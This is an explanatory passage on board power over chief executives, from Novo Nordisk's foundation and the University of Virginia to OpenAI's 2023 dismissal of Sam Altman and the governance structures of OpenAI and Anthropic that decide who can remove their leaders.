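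The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, with 77 per cent of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable. In August 2025 the company installed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, hoping to revive sales of Wegovy. The foundation then decided that the board needed to change too. The directors were willing to replace some members but wanted to preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted more extensive changes, according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025).

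On 21 October the company announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and six independent directors would leave. Shareholders elected their successors on 14 November. Only the four members elected by employees and Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, stayed.

The new chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, is a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk and also chairs the foundation (Fortune 2025). He said he would stay for at most three years. He knows the company very well, but he now leads both its board and the body that would have to replace that board if it failed. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data, companies that shared one or two directors with their foundations did well, but Hansmann and Thomsen did not separately examine companies that shared a chairman with their foundations.

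The other shareholders could not have prevented any of this, because together they had only 23 per cent of the votes. The foundation could act without persuading anyone else, which will have helped the company if the decision was right. But if it was wrong, nobody outside the foundation can replace the people who made it.

### When nobody can remove the supervisors

Voters can replace a whole council, and in Bell they replaced most of it. German workers can recall their representatives early, but only with three quarters of the votes cast, and shareholders can remove only their own side's members. So at a company like Volkswagen, no single group can replace the entire supervisory board. This protects each side from the other, but a coalition supporting a bad chief executive can also last until one of its members changes its mind.

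A self-appointing foundation board depends on its own members to notice when it is failing. Many Danish industrial foundations seem to have managed this for decades, but the foundations that controlled Danish savings banks did not. A 1988 law allowed these banks, which had been cooperatives, to become listed companies controlled by foundations. It required more than half of a foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too, so the supervisors were mostly supervising themselves. Only six of the 17 banks that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not watching them closely enough.

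The crisis also destroyed many banks with ordinary shareholders, so self-appointing boards were not the only problem. Hansmann and Thomsen think the lack of a founder also mattered. Directors who inherit a successful company from an admired entrepreneur may feel they should live up to the founder's example, but an act of parliament created the banks' foundations. In 2011 Denmark stopped a savings bank's directors from making up a majority of its foundation's board. It also banned the same person from chairing both boards. That ban covers only banks, so it does not affect Sørensen at Novo Nordisk.

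## When a board has the power to dismiss but cannot use it

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors were formally as secure as the board of a Danish industrial foundation. They filled their own vacancies, and no investor or employee could vote them out. On a Friday, four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the next Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

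Eleven years earlier, the University of Virginia's board forced out its president, then reinstated her 16 days after announcing her departure. Both boards had the formal authority to act as they did, and no court overruled either. They reversed their decisions because other people could leave, withhold money or, in Virginia, replace the board.

### Sixteen days in Virginia

Teresa Sullivan became president of the University of Virginia in August 2010. The state's governor appoints the university's board, and Helen Dragas, a property developer, led it as rector. On 8 June 2012 Dragas and her deputy, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that 15 of the 16 members wanted her to go, and she agreed to resign. Dragas had gathered this support by talking to members separately. The full board had never met to discuss the case against Sullivan or hear her answer it.

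The board announced the resignation on 10 June. Dragas said the university needed to change faster as money grew tighter, but she did not point to any particular failure. The student newspaper then obtained emails in which she and Kington had sent each other articles about online courses. They seem to have feared that the university was falling behind, although parts of it were already talking to Coursera, an online course company that the university signed up with that July.

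The faculty senate voted no confidence in the board's leaders on 14 June. Four days later Sullivan defended her gradual approach to the board while a large crowd gathered outside. The board met through the night and chose Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the commerce school, as interim president. Kington resigned the next day. Most of the deans asked for Sullivan back, and some donors threatened to stop giving. On 22 June Zeithaml suspended his work as interim president, and the governor, Bob McDonnell, said he would ask the whole board to resign if it did not settle the matter at its next meeting. On 26 June the board reinstated Sullivan unanimously, with Dragas voting in favour. Sullivan stayed until 2018.

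The American Association of University Professors investigated and in 2013 put most of the blame on the board's failure to understand the university and to inform itself. The association was not neutral, since it represents professors and the board had ignored them, but the university's accreditor also issued a formal warning over the board's conduct. Many university leaders in 2012 shared Dragas's worries about money and technology. But nobody could tell whether Sullivan was handling these problems badly, because the board had never examined the question.

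### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's directors had collected much more evidence. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and three of its directors left earlier in 2023, leaving six by autumn. Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly to Altman.

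Much of what is known about Altman's dismissal comes from sworn accounts that most of the people involved gave in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The suit was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

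The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

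The directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that she learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto of The Verge report that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had expressed extreme concern about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Directors also believed that Altman had misled them about safety procedures and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Toner said in court that no single act led to the dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

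One episode shows the strength and weakness of this evidence. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. According to TechYes, she had checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the review. Sutskever included what appears to be the same episode in his memo, but he testified that he never spoke to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had simply believed Murati. He had also named several people the directors might want to talk to, but did not recall any discussion of talking to them.

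### Five days at OpenAI

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

The directors told Altman by video call on Friday that he was dismissed. They announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the board was doing its duty.

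On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that the dismissal was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. This made the directors' reason sound much less serious than they thought it was, but they published nothing to correct it. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission.

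Sutskever also testified that over the weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the idea, but did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account is the memory, two years later, of one participant who had opposed the merger.

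By Sunday, Murati was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. In one, Altman complained that the directors had said all weekend that they wanted him back, so they may have been less firm in private than in public. That night the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and issued a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

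On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. In a letter, OpenAI staff threatened to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed within hours, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

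Many of the staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. It was doubtful whether the investors would complete the purchase without Altman.

The two sides agreed late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive and that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. How far he dictated these terms is disputed. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed him about having demanded that the old board be removed and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval. Altman said he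 had returned at the board's invitation, California Insider reports. D'Angelo had signed the dismissal and still kept his seat, so Altman evidently did not get everything he might have wanted.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had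 not explained how the review reached its conclusion and had not shared the report even with its own staff.

### Was the decision wrong, or only the way they carried it out?

Toner's defence of the decision holds even if Altman did nothing spectacular. Part-time directors who cannot believe the chief executive cannot judge his plans or the risks he is taking, so a dozen small deceptions may be a better reason to dismiss him than one large mistake. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board was not getting the information it needed to do its job. On this reading, the directors made a sound decision but then failed to explain it, line up a successor or prepare the people OpenAI depended on.

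The other reading is that the directors had not established their case. Much of it came from Murati through Sutskever, and she testified that her concerns were entirely about management. She also testified that Altman was not always honest with her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and regretted the misunderstandings. Toner had separately quarrelled with him over an academic paper she co-wrote, published that October, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

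The staff letter is weaker evidence for Altman than the number of signatures makes it seem, because most employees had never seen the evidence against him and most stood to lose money if the share sale failed. OpenAI's later success does not settle the matter either. KTVU gives its value as $852 billion, about ten times the price in that sale, but the nonprofit's directors were supposed to protect a mission rather than the share price. The review deserves some weight because its authors had far more access than any journalist. But the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and nobody outside can check its reasoning. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

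The sworn testimony has strengthened the claim that the directors had good reasons for distrust, since three former directors and Murati described similar problems. It has also made their preparation look worse than it did in 2023. The directors did not hold an inquiry in which Kwon and the others were interviewed. Doing so would have tested the accusations and given the directors something to show the staff.

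### When a dismissal will hold

The usual rule for a dismissal compares the chief executive with a likely replacement, but a board also has to consider whether it will be able to keep to its decision. Let $h$ be the chance that the dismissal lasts, $G$ what the organisation gains if it does, and $L$ what it loses if the board has to reverse itself. The board should go ahead only if $hG > (1-h)L$, which means

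$$h > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a reversal would do twice as much harm as a successful dismissal would do good, the board needs to be more than two thirds sure of success before it acts. The harm from a reversal can be large, because a chief executive who wins returns to a board that no longer includes the people who tried to remove him. Dismissing a chief executive who should go can therefore be a mistake at a time when the dismissal is too likely to be reversed.

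How likely the dismissal is to last depends heavily on the people who can leave. Suppose an employee's job and shares are worth $S$ to her if the company survives and nothing if it collapses, while a job elsewhere is worth $W$. If she puts the chance of survival at $r$, she stays if

$$r > \frac{W}{S}.$$

With invented figures of $2 million for $S$ and $400,000 for $W$, she stays if her estimate of $r$ is above 20 per cent. If another employer raises its offer to $1.6 million, her estimate has to be above 80 per cent. Microsoft made this kind of offer when it said it would match OpenAI's pay. Her estimate also depends on her colleagues, so every signature on a letter makes the next person more inclined to sign.

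Signing the letter was much easier than leaving, though. If it succeeded, nobody would have to change jobs, so even people who would never have gone to Microsoft had good reason to sign. Far fewer than 700 might have left, but the directors could find out only by risking the company. After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had a majority of the four-member board and could legally have refused to give in.

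A specific public reason gives staff grounds to think that the dismissal will last and that the board knows what it is doing. The directors in Virginia had only a general complaint about the pace of change. OpenAI's directors had many examples but published none of them, possibly to protect the people who had supplied them. Their charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" was serious enough to make people suspect a scandal, but too vague to persuade them once Lightcap had ruled out the obvious ones.

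A successor has to be willing to defend the decision as well as take the job. At the University of Virginia, the interim president stood aside after three days. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could do most of that herself by telling her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If the directors had questioned Murati properly before they signed, they could have learned that she wanted them to speak first, and they should not have gone ahead without knowing this.

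Before dismissing a chief executive, a board should know who can cut off its funds, who can hire away its staff, and whether a large transaction is pending. OpenAI's directors needed Microsoft's computing power but gave Microsoft almost no notice. They also acted just before a share sale that many employees were counting on. If they had waited a few weeks for the sale to close, employees would have had less to lose by staying neutral, but Altman would have had more time to find out about the plan.

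Directors also need legal advice about their own position. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by suggesting that the directors would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*). But a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission, which is not always the same as the company's survival. Directors are less able to answer the lawyer's argument if they first hear it during a crisis.

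Finally, the directors have to stay united. Dragas had gathered 15 of 16 votes in private conversations, but she soon lost that support in public. For a year, Sutskever had wanted Altman gone, but he changed his mind in three days. He testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Agreement based on a mistaken forecast like that will not last when things go wrong, so directors should discuss beforehand what they will do if most of the staff object.

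### A dismissal that held: Hewlett-Packard

Mark Hurd's departure from Hewlett-Packard in August 2010 is a useful comparison, because he was successful and had a powerful friend in Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle. The company's shares fell about 8 per cent on the next trading day and Ellison publicly attacked the directors, but Hurd did not return to Hewlett-Packard. Within a month, Ellison had hired him as Oracle's co-president.

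The directors could explain what he had done. A marketing contractor had accused him of sexual harassment, and the board hired outside lawyers to investigate. The lawyers did not find that he had broken the harassment policy, but they found inaccurate expense reports connected with her, and the company announced both findings when he left. The finance director, Cathie Lesjak, took over the same day and said she did not want the job permanently. Press accounts later described fierce arguments among the directors during the inquiry, but the board announced a single decision and no director publicly opposed it.

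The employees who could leave also had little reason to. Hurd's cost-cutting had made him unpopular with many of them, and Oracle had not offered jobs to his roughly 300,000 colleagues. The company did not depend on any investor for something it could not buy elsewhere. Hewlett-Packard sued when Oracle hired Hurd, and they settled within two weeks, with Hurd giving up part of the stock he had received on leaving.

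The directors had an easier task than OpenAI's, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve. With the same preparation, OpenAI's board might still have lost to another employer willing to hire the whole staff. A dismissal can also hold and still turn out badly. Hewlett-Packard had an interim chief executive ready but no permanent one, and Léo Apotheker, whom it eventually chose, lasted less than a year.

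The conditions also conflict. To prepare a successor, question witnesses or warn investors, a board must tell more people, any of whom may tell the chief executive. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman would stop them if he knew. Hewlett-Packard's board could investigate Hurd while he was still in office because he could not dismiss the directors or get rid of the complaint. Directors who fear that a chief executive will obstruct an inquiry can suspend him during the inquiry, which gives staff a reason to wait for the result. The model charter for American cities includes this procedure. A suspension might still have set off the same revolt at OpenAI.

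### What Toner and Sutskever have concluded since

In December 2023 Toner said the aim of dismissing Altman had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, which does not suggest that she wanted the company to collapse. On a podcast in May 2024 she said staff had signed the letter partly because they feared Altman and partly because they believed the company would end unless he returned immediately. The same month, she and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them.

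She has since said less about Altman and more about the industry. In September 2026, after OpenAI delayed a model over safety concerns, she called the delay a good decision but said the leading companies were locked in a race. She questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh the risks with a competitor close behind, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She told SRF that companies should have to disclose how they make decisions and should let independent auditors check their claims. Such auditors would not have had to rely on what Altman chose to tell the board.

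Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He also said that whoever leads very advanced AI will most likely be skilled at using power, so choosing this person will resemble choosing between politicians. If he is right, boards should expect this kind of resistance from other chief executives.

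Toner discussed the dismissal again in November 2026 on *Decoder*, The Verge's podcast. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she said she would of course do it again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She added that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, the situation is already bad, so she favours different structures that involve more people with more points of view. That argument holds even if Altman was honest with his board, and it applies equally to a board of four people whom nobody else could remove.

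## Who can remove the chief executive at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies

A nonprofit still has final authority over who runs OpenAI, as it did when four of its directors dismissed Altman in 2023. But it now exercises that authority through a second board, and it has promised two state governments that it will keep certain powers. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders, and neither can easily remove the chief executive alone.

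### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation then owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation has special rights to appoint all of the company's directors and to remove them at any time, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

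There are therefore two legal ways to remove Altman. The company's directors can dismiss him, or the Foundation can replace them with directors who will. The second way would help if the company's board became too close to him, but nearly every Foundation director also sits on that board (Fortune, 2026), so the decision would fall mostly to people who had already failed to dismiss him.

At the end of 2025, the second way, through the Foundation, made it hardly any easier to remove Altman. The Foundation had eight directors. Seven of them, including Altman, made up the company's board, and the eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. If everyone voted and a simple majority decided, dismissing Altman would have taken four of the seven votes on the company's board. Three opponents who lost there could have turned to the Foundation, but even with Kolter they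 would have had only four votes out of eight, one short of a majority. Unless Altman abstained or somebody changed their mind, the Foundation could not have removed a chief executive whom the company's board had just voted to keep.

A second director who sat only on the Foundation's board would have changed this, because those two directors and three opponents would have had five of the nine votes. OpenAI has since added directors, including finance executives in July 2026, so the exact numbers have changed. The outcome still depends on how many of the Foundation's directors stay off the company's board.

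Fortune also writes that Altman selected the current board. This is slightly overstated, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023 and was still a director after the reorganisation. But at the end of 2025, D'Angelo was the only outside director on either board who had joined before Altman became chief executive. The other six were what Coles and colleagues call co-opted directors, and they all knew that most of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman had lost their seats.

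Fried, a governance expert quoted by Fortune, worries more about the directors' freedom than about their loyalty. He argues that they aren't really any more constrained than the directors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks people should judge such an arrangement over decades and consider that less agreeable directors might replace them.

He gives Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. By 2025 that board was in court, accusing Unilever of deciding to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive without properly consulting the board. The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger rights than that board had, so a future dispute would probably be about how the Foundation used its power rather than whether it had any.

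### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had a say in the reorganisation because state attorneys general protect charitable assets. Both agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions. The Foundation must keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

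Another condition gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. In the example above, two such directors are just enough for the Foundation to overrule a company board that is one vote short of dismissing the chief executive, but not one that is two votes short.

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to these promises, but they cannot dismiss Altman. No condition specifies when the Foundation must act against him. The rule about safety questions also depends on what the mission is. According to Fortune, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the reorganisation. Fried thinks this matters less than it might appear.

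### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can demand further safeguards or stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The committee's chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same safety information as its directors.

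At the end of 2025, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he has specialist knowledge that most outside directors lack.

A committee can stop a release much more easily than a board can dismiss a chief executive. The committee does not have to find a successor or persuade staff that their leader is dishonest, and it can lift the order a month later if new tests are reassuring. But stopping a release leaves the chief executive in charge of preparing the next one. The committee's members can act against Altman only by voting as directors.

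In August and September 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its most capable models, and it then shelved the planned release of one called GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee has the power to stop a release, but it does not seem to be public whether it ordered any of this, approved it or was only told about it. If the committee did stop the release, OpenAI has a working check on its managers, but if the managers made the decision themselves, the episode is evidence of their caution at the time, and outsiders do not yet know what the committee would do if they were less cautious.

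Pressure on the committee may grow if OpenAI sells shares to the public. In June 2026, a month before the finance executives joined, the company filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan.

### Why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic explained its own design in 2023. In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. This does less harm to customers and suppliers, who can bargain with the company, than to members of the public, who might be hurt by a dangerous AI system but have no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI's effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, to be exceptionally large, and thought that the law had not caught up with them.

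Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of the problem, because shareholders would still have chosen all the directors. So Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much like the board of a Danish industrial foundation.

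Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events and did not expect them to interfere with ordinary business. For instance, it wanted them to make sure the company's leaders had a reason to test new models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might release something first.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust was to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic chose this gradual increase because it thought a young company worked better with simple governance, and it wanted time to correct an experiment before the stakes rose. Anthropic announced that the directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, who runs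 the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, however, thought a similar dismissal was possible.

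Hadfield was right about the law. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust still cannot dismiss the chief executive directly under the terms of the 2026 listing. But directors can, and the trust elects and removes directors.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes.

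Seven founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share always has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters because, unlike with ordinary dual-class shares, its votes increase as the number of other shares grows. Its voting power does not depend on how much of the company the founders own, although a founder who sells too many shares can lose membership of Founder LLC. That condition is much weaker than requiring the large personal stake Goshen and Hamdani wanted.

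Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore does not control the share alone. If the founders do not reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Public investors can therefore have a real say in shareholder votes only when the founders do not reach a majority.

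Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which the arrangement ends and Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, and the trust will keep its right to elect its portion of the directors.

### Who fills the seven seats

Press accounts differ on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust controls. NPR says it can appoint four. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also reports four. It says the other three seats go to Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and a director chosen by the founders' share and the Class A shares. But La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust controls only three seats outright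 and nominates the seventh director, whose appointment or removal also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee.

These accounts are consistent if the trust has four seats but fills only three of them freely. According to the prospectus, as quoted by La Nación, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four, and "generally" allows for an exception. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi also counts a majority of Class T directors but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the rest.

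Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require its nominating committee, which can veto the trust's choice, to be independent. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to KSL, and La Nación expects the founders to control it. The independence rule would have kept her off. Given what Guo and Masulis found about independent nominating committees, the exemption is significant.

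### Counting the votes

If Anthropic follows Delaware's default rules and all seven directors attend, the board needs four votes to dismiss Dario Amodei. He and his sister hold two of the three seats that shareholders elect, and the founders can decide who holds the third. If all three of these directors support him, the board can dismiss him only if all four Class T directors vote against him.

The trust can secure three of those votes because it can replace any of the three directors it elects freely. It has to persuade the seventh director, whom it cannot replace without the nominating committee's consent. If the trustees can act by majority, three trustees and the seventh director could therefore remove Amodei as chief executive.

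The chief executive would benefit if the seventh board seat became vacant and the trust and the committee could not agree on a candidate. The board would then have six members, and a three-three tie would leave him in place.

The other founders could not dismiss him on their own either. Four of them could use the Class F share to replace all three directors whom shareholders elect, but they would still need a vote from one of the trust's four directors. Together, the trust and most of the founders would have more than enough votes.

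Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board. The trust does not elect his seat, so only a shareholder vote could remove him, and the founders' share decides those votes. If the board dismissed him without cause, he might also keep his vote in Founder LLC, one of the founders' seven. Reuters lists the ways a founder can lose membership of the LLC, which include quitting, dying, selling too many shares and being removed for "cause".

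The founders could not reinstate a removed chief executive just by electing new directors, because they fill only three seats. In this respect, the trust's directors are more secure than directors at a company whose founder holds a majority of the votes. To overrule them, the founders would have to remove the trust's power.

### How the founders can dissolve the trust

Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders also agree, according to NPR. The 2023 design already had what Anthropic called a "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said then that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. NPR describes the shareholder vote needed to dissolve the trust as a simple majority, so the trust's main protection now seems to be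 that all seven founders must agree.

How much the shareholder vote adds depends on who can vote. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counted, their consent alone would decide it. But thezvi concludes that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also describes an alliance of the two, so the Class F share probably does not have its usual weight in this vote. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters. The number of these votes depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares the employees have pledged to charity.

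Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to release a very advanced model or test it for another couple of months. The trust's directors want to wait, but the founders and employees disagree and could combine to "neutralize" the trustees' control rights. Even if the founders and employees never did so, knowing that they could might make a director more willing to compromise.

The founders can dissolve the trust only if all seven agree, so a single founder who thinks the trustees are right can prevent it. The trust is most exposed when the founders are united against the trustees. Reuters notes that the seven have stayed together for the five years since they founded the company.

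### Would a dismissal last?

Anthropic's directors would have more bargaining power with investors and suppliers than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi, so it would not urgently need outside money. It has agreed to buy $111 billion of cloud computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, and most of its contracts of this kind cannot be cancelled. Neither supplier has an ordinary vote, and both would lose a very large customer if Anthropic collapsed.

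The staff would be harder to deal with. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the founders, who each have more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth still depended on the share price. Anthropic's directors and staff would see the loss in the share price within minutes, whereas OpenAI's directors had to guess how their decision would affect a private share sale.

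If Anthropic's board dismissed one of the company's seven founders, the other six might leave too. The founders had already left OpenAI together to start Anthropic.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that the trust can do much in ordinary circumstances. He told La Nación that it cannot make the company's daily decisions, and that if it disagrees with the directors it has to go to the trouble of removing them and may not be able to remove a majority. The trust can freely replace only three of the seven directors, which supports his view.

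Gadinis also points out that the trust and the founders have so far wanted the same things. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of what it could do in hacking tests, and it did not release a comparable model for general use until June. Gadinis thinks this delay was easier because the trust and the founders agreed, and because they believed Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. Since both sides favoured the delay, we can't tell from it which would prevail if they disagreed. He has some hope that the listing will help, because investors will ask questions and a public company has to answer many of them.

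The trustees' backgrounds also raise doubts about how well they could judge AI safety. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, while the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees may be well able to recognise a dishonest chief executive or a badly run board, but they would have more trouble judging whether a safety test was adequate, and might have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or hire outsiders.

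Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has spent his career getting drugs through safety reviews, which is useful experience with a similar problem. KSL names the members but does not mention a power to stop releases like the one OpenAI's committee has.

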